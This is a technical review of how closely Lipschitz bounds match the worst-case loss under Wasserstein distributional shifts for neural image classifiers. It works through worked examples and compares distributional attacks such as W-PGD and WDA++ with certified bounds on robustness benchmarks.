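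In some networks, most cells are bounded. For a network with two inputs and one hidden layer, each hidden unit switches along a line, and m lines in general position cut the plane into 1 + m + m(m − 1)/2 cells, of which only 2m are unbounded. With 100 units, 4,851 of the 5,051 cells are bounded. If the network has more inputs than hidden units, no cell is bounded, because it takes more inequalities than coordinates to enclose a region.

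Corollary 3.2 is also weaker than it needs to be, because it admits only directions in the interior of the recession cone. For example, suppose the margin is ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(x₂ − 1) and the sample point is (1, 0.5). The point's cell is a half-strip with x₂ between 0 and 1, and its recession cone is the single ray along (1, 0). A single ray has no interior in the plane, so the formula again has nothing to maximise over, even though the margin rises indefinitely along that ray at slope 1. Anyone computing l_N can drop the restriction to interior directions, because the network is affine along the whole ray.

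Neither l nor l_N is a valid bound for images whose pixels must stay between 0 and 1, because all the rays leave this range and the adversary cannot use points outside it.

### The one numerical comparison

Le and colleagues compare their bounds numerically on one ReLU classifier with two inputs, two classes and one hidden layer of eight units. It has at most 37 cells, 16 of them unbounded, so they are all easy to list. Le and colleagues plot a new curve for the lower bound as they include more of the reachable activation patterns. Each curve uses the largest slope found so far, so adding a cell never lowers the bound, and only an unbounded cell can raise it.

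They present the network as an example where the lower and upper bounds match, which gives the exact worst-case loss without solving for it separately. The match shows that the condition in Theorem 3.1 can hold for a nonlinear network, but a single chosen example doesn't show how often it holds.

The same figure includes the loss reached by projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard attack that takes repeated small steps up the slope of the loss and keeps each example within ε of its starting point. PGD is a pointwise attack, so it can match the Lipschitz bound only if every example's loss rises by L per unit of distance from the first step. This cannot happen under cross-entropy at any positive budget, because the slope is strictly below L at every input. For a network whose upper and lower bounds match, any gap between PGD and the bounds therefore comes from the attack rather than from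 slack in the Lipschitz bound.

This is the paper's only comparison with the exact worst-case loss. The other experiments measure accuracy under attack and running time, on networks for which nobody has computed V(ε).

### Moving whole examples

The robust lower bound in Theorem 6 of Kuhn and colleagues' 2019 tutorial also works on bounded inputs. Each example moves as a whole, and some can move farther than others as long as the average distance is at most ε. If the loss is concave, the bound is exact, because splitting an example's mass between several points never gives a higher average loss than moving it whole. Finding the best moves is then also a convex problem. A network's loss is generally not concave, so a search may miss the best moves, but any moves it finds still give a valid lower bound.

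Kuhn and colleagues give a small example of how far the lower bound can fall below the exact value when sample points cannot be split. The loss is ReLU(x − 1), inputs cannot exceed 2, and the sample is a single point at x = 0. With a budget of 1, moving the whole point reaches x = 1 at most, where the loss is still zero. Moving half its mass to x = 2 uses the same budget and raises the average loss to 0.5, which is the exact value.

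With 100 examples at 0 instead of one, the adversary can move 50 of them to x = 2 and reach 0.5 without splitting any. More generally, Kuhn and colleagues report that if a worst distribution exists for a sample of N examples, there is one with at most N + 1 points. All examples share one budget, so at most one has to be split.

On a bounded input space, this limits how far the best robust lower bound can fall short. Moving all the mass of the worst distribution's split example to the nearer of its two destinations uses less of the budget and lowers the average loss by at most 1/N times the range of the loss. For 10,000 images and a loss between 0 and 20, the shortfall is at most 0.002. For large samples of images, nearly all the difficulty is therefore in finding the right destinations.

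Chu and colleagues bound V(ε) from below by giving every example its own budget of ε, finding the worst-case loss for each example alone, and averaging the results. This method allows an example's mass to be split, but not budget to be moved from one example to another. Take the earlier case with half the sample at 0 and half at 2, where the loss is |x| up to |x| = 1 and has slope 1/2 beyond. At ε = 0.5, the two single-example rises are 0.5 and 0.25. Their average is 0.375, but the exact rise is 0.5, because the adversary does better by spending the whole budget on the half at 0. At ε = 1, the averaged bound is exact.

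### Sampled gradients

Listing cells and solving for worst cases both become expensive for large networks, whereas a gradient at a single input costs one backward pass. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, introduced a score called CLEVER that estimates a local Lipschitz constant from many such gradients. The score concerns one image at a time and approximates its certified distance, which is the predicted class's lead over a rival divided by the Lipschitz constant of their logit difference near the image. CLEVER replaces the true constant with an estimate:

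1. Draw batches of random points from a ball of radius R around the image.
2. Compute the dual norm of the gradient of the logit difference at each point, and keep the largest value in each batch.
3. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution, a standard model for maxima that have an upper limit, to these values.
4. Take the upper limit of the fitted distribution as the Lipschitz constant. The score is the lead divided by this constant, or R if that is smaller.

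CLEVER estimates a lower bound on the distance to the nearest misclassified input, which corresponds to an upper bound on the loss, not a lower one. If sampling misses a steep region, the estimated Lipschitz constant is too small and the network appears more robust than it is.

Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, shows that sampled gradients can easily miss the steepest parts of a network. He puts a staircase function in front of a fragile network, rounding each input to one of 255 levels per unit. The rounding hardly changes the predictions, but it makes the gradient zero almost everywhere, so CLEVER treats the network as constant. A staircase has no finite Lipschitz constant, so he replaces its jumps with narrow, steep ramps. For a one-dimensional input, if the ramps take up a millionth of each step, the slope on them is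 a million times the original, yet 20,000 random points would all miss them with a probability of 98 per cent.

Goodfellow adds that rounding errors in ordinary software can flatten gradients in the same way, for instance when sigmoid units saturate, and that the method gives no warning when this happens. He objects more generally that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound".

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *On Extensions of CLEVER*, replied that the score is a tool for network designers, who know whether their network contains a staircase. Such a user can apply the rounding on the forward pass and treat it as the identity when computing the gradient, a technique called Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation. They tested this on a 121-layer ImageNet network and 100 random images, leaving out those the network misclassified. One transformation cut the colour depth from 8 bits to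 3, and the other was JPEG compression. The table gives the average ℓ2 scores for three choices of rival class, with the average length of the changes found by the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest change that produces a chosen class:

| Rival class | No transformation | 3-bit colour | JPEG | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runner-up | 0.142 | 0.102 | 0.115 | 0.206 |
| Random | 0.356 | 0.262 | 0.278 | 0.528 |
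| Least likely | 0.447 | 0.347 | 0.363 | 0.661 |

The transformations no longer inflate the scores, so the reply handles the specific staircase Goodfellow built. It doesn't answer his general objection, because the substituted gradient belongs to a different function and the user has to know which component to replace. Weng and colleagues also point out that they take gradients of the logits, which avoids saturation at the output, but units inside the network can still saturate. Average scores below the attack distances are consistent with a valid lower bound, but an invalid estimate can produce them too.

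A second version of the score, from the same paper, uses the gradient at the image and an estimate of the largest curvature nearby. On a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network, the average scores of the two versions were 0.024 and 0.026 for the runner-up class, against an attack distance of 0.101. For a random class they were 0.049 and 0.036, against 0.264. Agreement between the two versions is weak evidence that either is right, since both rely on random points from the same kind of ball. The attack distances are about four to seven times the scores, which could be because the scores are too low or because the attack is weak.

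Later exact computations support the concern that sampling can miss steep regions, even without deliberate masking. In the experiments described earlier, Jordan and Dimakis found that the largest sampled gradient norm was well below the true Lipschitz constant on ordinary small networks. They did not extrapolate from their samples, as CLEVER does with a Weibull fit. That fit is meant to close the gap, but it is not guaranteed to.

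A sampled gradient is not a lower bound on the growth of V(ε) either. If a network's logit is ReLU(x − 1) − ReLU(x − 2) and the example is at 0, the slope at any point sampled between 1 and 2 is 1, twice the rate at which the worst-case loss can grow. If the margin is ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1) and the example is at 0.5, the slope at every point within 0.4 of the example is 1, half the true rate. Because the estimate can be too high or too low, it cannot show whether a Lipschitz bound is loose.

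### Computing the exact value

For a small ReLU network on a box, the dual formula for V(ε) makes an exact calculation possible. For a given penalty λ per unit of distance, each example needs the destination with the largest loss minus λ times the distance. With the margin loss and the ℓ1 or ℓ∞ norm, this is a mixed-integer linear program:

1. Set up each ReLU unit as in LipMIP, with limits a and b on its input v over the box and a 0–1 variable s for whether it is active.
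2. Describe the unit's output z by the inequalities z ≥ 0, z ≥ v, z ≤ bs and z ≤ v − a(1 − s), which together force z = ReLU(v).
3. Maximise the margin minus λ times the distance, once per rival class or with extra 0–1 variables that select the rival.
4. Average the distances of the best destinations over the sample. If the average is above ε, raise λ, and if it is below ε, lower it.

A case small enough to solve by hand uses the margin ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1) again, with inputs between 0 and 3 and one example each at 0.5 and 2. Moving the first example to x = 3 raises its loss by 4.5 over a distance of 2.5, or 1.8 per unit. Moving the second to x = 3 gains 2 over a distance of 1. For a budget of 1:

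| λ | Example at 0.5 | Example at 2 | Average distance | Dual value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | stays | moves to 3 | 0.5 | 1.95 |
| 1.7 | moves to 3 | moves to 3 | 1.75 | 1.975 |
| 1.8 | stays or moves to 3 | moves to 3 | 0.5 to 1.75 | 1.9 |

The dual value is an upper bound on the rise in loss for every λ, and its minimum, 1.9, is the exact worst-case rise. The worst distribution moves all of the second example and 40 per cent of the first. The Lipschitz bound is 2, about 5 per cent too high. Moving only whole examples raises the loss by at most 1.75, which is well below the exact value because the sample has only two points.

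The procedure bounds V(ε) from both sides before it finishes. Two plans, one with an average distance below ε and one above, can be mixed so that the average distance is exactly ε, and the mixture's loss is a lower bound on V(ε). In the example, mixing the plans for λ = 1.9 and λ = 1.7 already gives a lower bound of 1.9. If the solver stops early, its current upper limits still give a valid upper bound, and the best destinations it has found can give a lower one.

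Cross-entropy is not piecewise linear, so it does not fit this program directly. With two classes, one can replace ln(1 + e^margin) with a piecewise-linear function that stays within, say, 0.001 of it. The worst-case loss then changes by at most 0.001.

Kuhn and colleagues' Theorem 8 shows that if the loss is the maximum of J concave functions on a convex set, the worst-case loss is the value of a finite convex program, with no integer variables. Every ReLU margin has this form. For example, ReLU(x − 1) − ReLU(x − 2) is the larger of 0 and min(x − 1, 1), so J = 2. A network may need as many concave functions as it has cells. That is a manageable number for the network in Le and colleagues' figure, which needs up to 37, but it becomes impractically large for networks with many units and inputs.

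The mixed-integer method avoids listing the cells, but it solves a program for every example and every trial value of λ. LipMIP took 69 seconds on the MNIST network with 60 hidden units. If each program here took as long, 10,000 examples and ten values of λ would take about 80 days on one machine. These programs could be faster, because they encode only the network's output and not its gradient, or slower, because they search the whole pixel box instead of a small region. At the same speed, measuring the slack in a small network's certificate on a sample of 100 images would take less than a day.

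## What do attacks on the whole distribution find?

Nobody can compute V(ε) exactly for the large image classifiers on public benchmarks, but attacks give lower bounds on it. Researchers usually report the results of attacks as accuracy, the share of examples the network classifies correctly. The worst-case accuracy is the lowest accuracy over all distributions within the budget, so the accuracy under any attack within the budget is an upper bound on it.

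A pointwise attack moves every example by at most ε, while a distributional attack only has to stay within a budget on average. It can move some examples farther than ε, leave others alone, and split an example's mass between two places.

### Four examples and one budget

Suppose a network classifies four examples correctly, and the nearest inputs where its prediction changes are at distances of 0.01, 0.02, 0.06 and 0.20. A pointwise attack with ε = 0.03 changes the first two predictions but cannot change the others, so the accuracy under attack is 50 per cent.

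An order-1 budget of 0.03 limits only the average move, so the four examples can move a total of 0.12. Flipping the three nearest examples uses 0.01 + 0.02 + 0.06 = 0.09. The remaining 0.03 is enough to move 15 per cent of the last example's mass a distance of 0.20. The adversary therefore flips 3.15 of the 4 examples, and the accuracy is 21.25 per cent.

No other plan does better. As Ho-Nguyen and Wright (2020) show in *Adversarial Classification via Distributional Robustness with Wasserstein Ambiguity*, the adversary faces a fractional knapsack problem. Every example is worth the same and its price is its distance to misclassification, so the best strategy is to buy the cheapest first. If dᵢ is that distance, and zero for an example the network already gets wrong, then

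worst-case error rate = min over t > 0 of { tε + (1/N) Σᵢ max(0, 1 − t·dᵢ) }.

Every t gives an upper bound on the error rate. In the example, t = 5 gives 0.15 + 0.6375 = 0.7875, which matches the accuracy of 21.25 per cent.

If the budget is small enough, the increase in the error rate depends only on the nearest correctly classified example. Up to ε = 0.0025, the adversary uses its whole budget to move the example at distance 0.01, and the error rate rises by 100ε. Ho-Nguyen and Wright conclude that training against a small enough order-1 ball gives a maximum-margin classifier, which keeps the nearest correctly classified example as far as possible from misclassification.

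At order 2, flipping an example uses an amount of the budget equal to its squared distance, and the total budget is 4 × 0.03² = 0.0036. Flipping the two nearest examples uses 0.0005. The remaining 0.0031 is enough to flip 86 per cent of the weight of the example at 0.06, which leaves an accuracy of 28.5 per cent.

The pointwise attack flips two of the four examples, which requires moving them by 0.01 and 0.02, an average of 0.0075 over all four. An attack with an order-1 budget of 0.0075 can therefore do as much damage as one with a pointwise budget of 0.03.

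### W-PGD

According to Bai, He and colleagues (2023), in *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks*, even researchers who used distributional threats to motivate their training methods had tested the trained networks with pointwise attacks. They extended PGD to a distributional attack, W-PGD, which repeats these steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss at every image.
2. Move each image along the dual-norm maximiser of its gradient. At order 2, the length of the step is proportional to the gradient's dual norm, so images with a steeper loss move farther.
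3. Multiply all the displacements by one common factor, so that the order-p distance from the original sample equals ε.
4. Clip every pixel to the range from 0 to 1.

The step lengths come from a first-order formula for the worst-case loss at small budgets. At order infinity, all steps have the same length and the method reduces to ordinary PGD.

The choice of loss matters more for an attack on the whole distribution than for a pointwise attack. Cross-entropy keeps rising after an image crosses the decision boundary, so the attack keeps using budget on images that are already misclassified. Bai and colleagues therefore introduce ReDLR, which modifies an existing attack loss called DLR. DLR divides the margin by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits. ReDLR equals DLR for a correctly classified image and zero for a misclassified one, so W-PGD has no gradient to follow once the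 prediction is wrong.

They compared the losses on the top networks in RobustBench, a public collection of classifiers built to resist pointwise attacks. AutoAttack, its standard test, combines several pointwise attacks. The average accuracies on CIFAR-10, in per cent, were:

| Norm and budget | AutoAttack, order ∞ | W-PGD with cross-entropy, order 2 | W-PGD with DLR, order 2 | W-PGD with ReDLR, order 2 |
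|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | 57.66 | 61.32 | 79.00 | 45.46 |
| ℓ2, 0.5 | 75.78 | 74.62 | 78.69 | 61.69 |

The order-2 ball contains the order-infinity ball, so the worst-case accuracy over the order-2 ball cannot be higher. Yet under the ℓ∞ norm, W-PGD with DLR, which searches the order-2 ball, leaves accuracy 21 points higher than AutoAttack, which searches the order-infinity ball. High accuracy under a distributional attack may therefore mean only that the attack used the wrong objective.

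Even with ReDLR, W-PGD can miss the worst case. Bai and colleagues ran the Carlini–Wagner attack on 1,000 correctly classified ImageNet images, and it made the classifier mislabel all of them, with a root-mean-square distance of 0.000711. When they gave W-PGD that distance as its order-2 budget, it succeeded on 934, leaving accuracy at 6.6 per cent even though a distribution with zero accuracy existed within the budget. W-PGD was faster, taking about 50 minutes against 4.5 hours, but the two attacks ran on different graphics processors.

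### WDA

Le and colleagues propose the Wasserstein Distributional Attack (WDA), which treats each image separately and may split its mass. The parameter κ ≥ 1 controls the split. For each image, the attack works as follows:

1. Compute the gradient of each rival class's margin.
2. Take a step of fixed length along the dual-norm maximiser of each gradient. This gives one candidate image per rival.
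3. Project each candidate onto the ball of radius κ^(1/p)·ε around the original image.
4. Keep the candidate with the largest margin and repeat from there. After 10 probing steps, follow only the rival that won the last comparison, up to a total of 20 steps.
5. Move a share 1/κ of the image's mass to the final point and leave the rest at the original.

Fixing one rival class stops the attack from switching between classes. The radius in step 3 keeps the attack within the budget, because moving a share 1/κ of the mass over a distance κ^(1/p)·ε contributes (1/κ) × κε^p = ε^p to the average. With κ = 1, WDA is a pointwise attack. With κ = 2, it moves half of each image's mass up to 2ε at order 1, or up to 1.41ε at order 2.

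WDA gives every image the same budget, which can make splitting counterproductive. In the case with four examples, κ = 2 at order 1 extends the reach to 0.06. The attack flips three examples, but only half the mass of each, so the accuracy is 62.5 per cent, compared with 50 per cent without splitting. With κ = 2, the accuracy cannot fall below half the accuracy on unaltered images.

### WDA++

A second version, WDA++, can move budget from difficult images to easy ones. It first estimates what each flip costs and then allocates the budget:

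1. If the network already misclassifies an image, set its distance to zero.
2. Otherwise, step towards the rivals with the highest logits, as in WDA but without the projection, until the prediction changes. If it doesn't change within the step limit, set the distance to infinity.
3. Use a binary search along the last step to find where the prediction changes, and record the distance dᵢ from the original image.
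4. Sort the images by dᵢ and flip the cheapest first, at a price of dᵢ^p each, until the total budget Nε^p runs out.

To save time, Le and colleagues consider only 5 rivals on CIFAR-10, 10 on CIFAR-100 and 20 on ImageNet. Like CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 is a set of small photographs, but it has 100 classes.

The allocation in step 4 is the greedy solution of the knapsack problem. It would give the exact worst-case accuracy if the distances were exact. But the search in step 2 finds a point where the prediction changes, which may not be the nearest one, so it can overestimate the distances. The true worst-case accuracy can therefore be lower than the WDA++ estimate.

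Le and colleagues emphasise that their attacks can use 2N points for N images. WDA++ makes little use of this freedom, because it splits at most one image, the last one, when the remaining perturbation budget is too small to move it completely. Its advantage over pointwise attacks comes from moving different images different distances.

### Results on image classifiers

Le and colleagues tested the attacks on 20 networks from RobustBench: 13 for CIFAR-10, three for CIFAR-100 and four for ImageNet. The table gives the accuracy in per cent for one network from each dataset, all under the ℓ∞ norm:

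| Network | Budget | Unaltered images | AutoAttack, order ∞ | W-PGD, order 2 | WDA++, order 2 | WDA++, order 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-94-16 | 8/255 | 93.68 | 73.71 | 58.71 | 46.46 | 32.90 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-28-10 | 8/255 | 73.85 | 39.18 | 24.64 | 10.85 | 6.71 |
| ImageNet, Swin-L | 4/255 | 78.62 | 59.68 | 48.68 | 30.96 | 17.96 |

The two order-2 columns use the same ball, so the difference between them comes from the attacks. WDA++ left a lower accuracy than W-PGD on all 20 networks, by 0.55 to 19.2 points. Le and colleagues attribute this to W-PGD rescaling all displacements by the same factor. Images that are hard to flip use up part of the budget, and the rescaling then shortens the moves of images that were about to flip.

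Splitting every image equally worked much less well. At order 2, WDA with κ = 2 left a higher accuracy than WDA with κ = 1 on all 20 networks, for example 77.09 against 74.05 per cent on the CIFAR-10 network in the table. At order 1, κ = 2 lowered this network's accuracy to 65.25 per cent, but it was still weaker than the pointwise version on the three CIFAR-100 networks.

The search directions themselves add little. Le and colleagues also replaced the PGD component of A³, an existing combination of pointwise attacks, with WDA. In their table, the two versions differ by at most 0.09 points, and the original lowers accuracy more on four of the six CIFAR-10 networks tested under the ℓ2 norm. This conflicts with their statement that the WDA version consistently achieves the lowest accuracy among the combined attacks on CIFAR-10.

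The accuracies also show roughly how far WDA++ moves the images. On the CIFAR-10 network at order 1, it lowers accuracy from 93.68 to 32.90 per cent, flipping 60.78 per cent of the mass with an average budget of 8/255. The flipped mass therefore moves at most 13.2/255 on average (8/0.6078 ≈ 13.2), about 1.6 times the pointwise limit. The same calculation gives 11.9/255 for the CIFAR-100 network and 6.6/255 for the ImageNet network. Moderate changes to many images are enough to cause the large drops in accuracy.

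The ranking of networks can depend on the attack. Of the seven CIFAR-10 networks tested under ℓ∞, one has the second-lowest accuracy under AutoAttack (63.89 per cent) but the highest under WDA++ at order 1 (36.27 per cent). Its predictions may be unusually hard to change with moves somewhat longer than 8/255. WDA may also be a poor attack on this network, since its pointwise version lowers accuracy by 2.5 points less than AutoAttack does, compared with a gap of less than 0.8 points on the other CIFAR-10 networks.

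### Do benchmarks overestimate robustness?

Le and colleagues conclude that standard benchmarks "significantly overestimate robustness". They argue that Lipschitz certificates cover the order-1 ball, so an attack limited to the order-infinity ball cannot show how vulnerable a network is to the shifts those certificates allow. This is a sound objection to comparing AutoAttack with an order-1 certificate, because part of the gap between the two would remain even if both the attack and the bound were perfect.

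These results do not contradict the benchmark figures, because RobustBench measures a smaller threat set, in which no CIFAR-10 image changes by more than 8/255 under the ℓ∞ norm. WDA with κ = 1 searches this set and finds slightly fewer misclassifications than AutoAttack on the CIFAR-10 network in the table. The drop from 73.71 to 32.90 per cent comes from allowing the attack to move some images farther.

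For the same ε, the adversary is also much stronger at order 1. AutoAttack flips 19.97 per cent of the images by changing each by at most 8/255, so these changes average at most 1.6/255 over the whole sample. An order-1 adversary with a budget of 8/255 could make all those flips and have at least 80 per cent of its budget left.

The appropriate threat set depends on what the budget represents. If 8/255 is meant to be the largest change people would overlook in a single image, an average budget is too permissive. An adversary with an average budget also needs to compare the images before deciding which to attack. A fixed limit per image makes less sense for natural shifts. *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* (Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of lighting and weather, whose effect on images varies with time and place.

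*Wasserstein distributional adversarial training for deep neural networks* (2025) extends TRADES, a method for training against pointwise attacks, to the larger set of distributional attacks.

### Low accuracy and high loss

The gap between V(ε) and the Lipschitz bound concerns the average loss, so none of these accuracies measures it. An adversary who wants to lower accuracy should move points just past the decision boundary, but moving a little probability mass very far may raise the average loss more.

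The linear classifier with the margin 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 2 and one example at (0, 0) shows how different the two plans can be. Under the ℓ2 norm, the decision boundary is 0.4 away. For an order-1 budget of 0.1, the results are:

| Plan | Share of mass moved | Distance | Fall in accuracy | Rise in cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move to the boundary | 25% | 0.4 | 25 points | 0.142 |
| Move very far | 0.1% | 100 | 0.1 points | 0.498 |

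The Lipschitz bound on the rise in loss is 0.5, which is exact here. The plan that reduces accuracy the most achieves only 28 per cent of that rise, so judging the bound by this plan would wrongly suggest that it is loose.

WDA++ follows the first of these plans by placing each flipped image at the point where the prediction changes. With K classes, the cross-entropy there is at most about ln K, or 2.3 for CIFAR-10, because the true class is nearly tied for the highest probability. WDA pushes the margin higher, but with κ = 2 it reaches only 2ε at order 1. The theoretical worst case on an unbounded input space may move mass arbitrarily far. Even in the pixel box, an image can move by up to 1 in the ℓ∞ norm, about 32 times a budget of 8/255.

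Testing a Lipschitz bound on these networks would require comparing the average loss on the attacked distribution with V(0) + Lε, using the same loss and norm for both. Le and colleagues did this for their small network with two inputs.

### Are the moved images valid?

A distribution of images is a valid attack on a classifier only if every pixel lies between 0 and 1. W-PGD clips pixels to this range. The algorithms that Le and colleagues print for WDA and WDA++ do not, and WDA's projection limits only the distance from the original image, so a black pixel could move from 0 to −0.03. If the experiments followed the printed algorithms, some of the moved images may be invalid, and the reported accuracies may be lower than these attacks could achieve with valid images.

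Clipping the images afterwards would keep the attack within its budget, since it only moves pixels closer to their original values. But some predictions could change back, so the accuracy would have to be measured again.

The pointwise results suggest that any invalid pixels have little effect at short distances. On all 13 CIFAR-10 networks, WDA with κ = 1 leaves accuracy slightly higher than AutoAttack does, so invalid pixels have not given it a visible advantage. The evidence is weaker for WDA++, which moves images farther and has no projection.

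### From a Lipschitz constant to accuracy

A Lipschitz constant can also bound the worst-case accuracy from below. It does so through certified distances like those described earlier. If M is the pairwise margin constant, and the lead of a correctly classified example is the true class's logit minus the largest rival logit, then

distance to a label change ≥ lead / M.

If we use these lower limits as prices in the knapsack problem, the adversary can afford at least as many flips as with the true distances. The resulting accuracy is a guaranteed minimum. Suppose M = 10 and the four examples from before have the following leads:

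| Lead | Lead / M | True distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| 1.2 | 0.12 | 0.20 |

With ε = 0.03 at order 1, the total budget is 0.12. Flipping the three nearest examples now takes 0.08 of it, and the remaining 0.04 is enough to flip a third of the last one. The guaranteed accuracy is 16.7 per cent, compared with the true value of 21.25 per cent. If the best available constant were 20 instead of 10, each flip would take half as much. All four would then take 0.10, which is less than the budget, and the guarantee would fall to zero. The layer products in Jordan and Dimakis's tests were too large by more than a factor of two.

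This guarantee is itself a Lipschitz bound for a different loss. Replacing dᵢ with leadᵢ/M in the formula for the worst-case error rate, and t with sM, gives

worst-case error rate ≤ (1/N) Σᵢ ramp(s × leadᵢ) + sMε for every s > 0.

The ramp function is 1 for values up to 0, falls linearly to 0 at 1, and is 0 for larger values. The ramp loss has Lipschitz constant sM, so the right-hand side has the form V(0) + Lε. The average ramp loss is never smaller than the error rate, because the loss is 1 on every misclassified input.

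For a linear classifier with two classes, the distance to a label change is exactly the lead divided by M, so the bound is exact at the best value of s. Ho-Nguyen and Wright derive the same kind of regularised ramp loss for training linear classifiers. In the example with one point at (0, 0), the lead is 2 and M = 5. At ε = 0.1, s = 0.5 gives a worst-case error rate of 25 per cent, matching the table of plans above.

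Cross-entropy gives a much weaker guarantee for the same point. Its worst-case value is 0.127 + 0.5 = 0.627, and dividing by log 2 gives an upper bound of 90 per cent on the error rate. The Lipschitz bound on the cross-entropy is exact, so all the slack comes from converting the loss into an error rate. An evaluation that needs a guarantee on accuracy should therefore use the leads directly.

Kumar and colleagues avoid using the network's Lipschitz constant, because it becomes extremely large for deep networks. Instead, they add random noise to every input before classifying it. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ and an order-1 budget ε in the ℓ2 norm, the expected accuracy of the randomised classifier falls by at most erf(ε/(2√2σ)), where erf is the error function. For σ = 0.25, this bound is 15.9 percentage points at ε = 0.1 and 68.3 points at ε = 0.5. The guarantee holds for any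 network but applies only to its randomised version, so the fall is measured from the accuracy on noisy inputs. More noise lowers the bound but makes the images harder to classify.

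## Which other bounds come closer when the Lipschitz bound is loose?

The Lipschitz bound uses the same slope for every sample, every budget and every order of the Wasserstein ball. A bound closer to V(ε) needs more information about the loss, such as its gradients at the examples or how much it can rise within a given distance of them.

### A first-order formula for higher orders

The order-1 bound overestimates the worst-case loss at higher orders, where long moves use up the budget quickly. For small budgets at those orders, the worst-case increase in loss depends on how steep the loss is at the examples themselves.

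Let gᵢ be the dual norm of the gradient at example i. A short move of length dᵢ in the steepest direction raises the loss there by about gᵢdᵢ. The adversary therefore chooses the distances to maximise the average of gᵢdᵢ, while keeping the average of dᵢ^p at or below ε^p. By Hölder's inequality, the maximum gives the first-order estimate mentioned earlier for smooth networks:

V(ε) ≈ V(0) + ε × (average of gᵢ^q)^(1/q), where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

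The best distances are proportional to gᵢ^(q−1), so at finite orders steeper examples move farther. For two examples with gradient norms of 1 and 3, the results are:

| Order p | q | Initial slope of V | Distances moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| ∞ | 1 | 2 | ε and ε |
| 2 | 2 | 2.24 | 0.45ε and 1.34ε |
| 1 | ∞ | 3 | 0 and 2ε |

If the loss has a slope of 10 somewhere far from both examples, the Lipschitz bound has a slope of 10 in every row. The order-1 row includes only short moves, so the true slope there can be higher than 3.

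Bai and colleagues use this formula for orders above 1 and require only that the loss be Lipschitz. The formula is still not a certificate, because it does not bound the error at any particular budget. For the two-unit ReLU network from earlier, the margin has slope 0 at the example, so the formula gives a rise of 0 at every budget, but the exact rise at order 2 is ε²/4 for budgets up to 2.

At order 1, the formula approaches the Lipschitz bound as the sample grows. Gao and colleagues prove this for Lipschitz losses and data with a continuous density. If each example has probability δ of falling in a region where the slope is nearly L, then the probability that n independent examples all fall outside it is (1 − δ)^n, which tends to zero as n grows. The argument needs δ to be positive, which a continuous density does not guarantee, and convergence is slow if δ is small.

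### Adding a remainder term

For smooth losses, Gao and colleagues turn the approximation into a bound. Suppose the gradient changes by at most H per unit of distance, measured in the dual norm. A move of length d from example i then raises the loss by at most gᵢd + Hd²/2. At order 2 or higher, the average of d² is at most ε², so

V(ε) ≤ V(0) + ε × (average of gᵢ^q)^(1/q) + Hε²/2.

Gao and colleagues write the last term as Hε², but integrating the slope along the path gives the smaller term used here. On an unbounded input space, subtracting this smaller term instead of adding it gives a lower bound on V(ε).

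The linear classifier with the margin 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 2 and one example at (0, 0) shows how close this comes. Under the ℓ2 norm, its cross-entropy has a slope of 0.596 at the example, with L = 5 and H = 6.25. At order 2, the adversary does best by moving all the mass by ε, and the rises in loss are:

| Budget ε | First-order formula | Exact rise | With remainder | Lipschitz bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
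| 0.01 | 0.0060 | 0.0061 | 0.0063 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 0.060 | 0.074 | 0.091 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 2.92 | 3.72 | 5 |

The bound with the remainder is lower than the Lipschitz bound up to ε = 1.41. Beyond that, the squared term makes it worse.

Gao and colleagues also allow H to vary from example to example, and replace it in the bound with an average of order q. For finite orders this average is too small. For example, a sample may contain 100 examples, all with zero gradient. At one of them the loss grows like x²/2, so H = 1 there. The others lie so far away on a flat stretch of the loss that their H is nearly zero. With a small order-2 budget ε, the adversary can move the first example by 10ε and raise the average loss by ε²/2, but the remainder in the published bound is only about 0.1ε². The correct average has order p/(p − 2), which for an order-2 budget means the largest H in the sample.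 Gao and colleagues use this larger average in the proof of their asymptotic theorem, so the error does not affect that result.

The remainder does not help with ReLU networks, because their gradients jump between activation cells and no finite H exists. For smooth networks with a finite H, we still need a valid upper bound on H, which means bounding second derivatives over the whole input space.

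### Bounds on accuracy from the average loss

Bai and colleagues use the first-order formula to estimate the worst-case accuracy. Let A be the accuracy on the original sample, C the average loss on correctly classified examples and W the average loss on misclassified ones. If every flipped example raised its loss by at least W − C, a limited rise in loss would leave room for only a limited number of flips:

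fall in accuracy ≤ (V(ε) − V(0)) / (W − C).

Suppose A is 90 per cent, C = 0.1 and W = 2.1, so that V(0) = 0.3. If the first-order formula gives a rise of 0.2, accuracy falls by at most 0.2/2 = 10 points, to 80 per cent.

Bai and colleagues estimate V(ε) in two ways, with the first-order formula and with the average loss after a single attack step. They use the lower of the two resulting accuracies as the lower bound. The upper bound is the accuracy after the same attack step. Both bounds require little more than one gradient per image.

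The lower bound relies on the strong assumption that, for every distribution in the ball, the correctly classified examples as a group have moved much less than ε from the original correctly classified group, and likewise for the misclassified examples. Bai and colleagues interpret this as requiring the classes to be well separated. Taken literally, the assumption fails for ordinary data, because an adversary can shift all the correctly classified images by ε in a direction that changes no predictions.

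Without the assumption, the bound can be badly wrong. Suppose nine examples have a margin of −0.01, a tenth has a margin of 5, and the margin rises by 1 per unit of distance. At order infinity with ε = 0.02, the adversary can get all ten misclassified, so accuracy falls from 90 per cent to zero. The average margin loss rises by only 0.02, and W − C is 5.01, so the formula gives a maximum fall of 0.4 percentage points. The bound fails because flipping an example near the decision boundary can raise the loss by far less than W − C.

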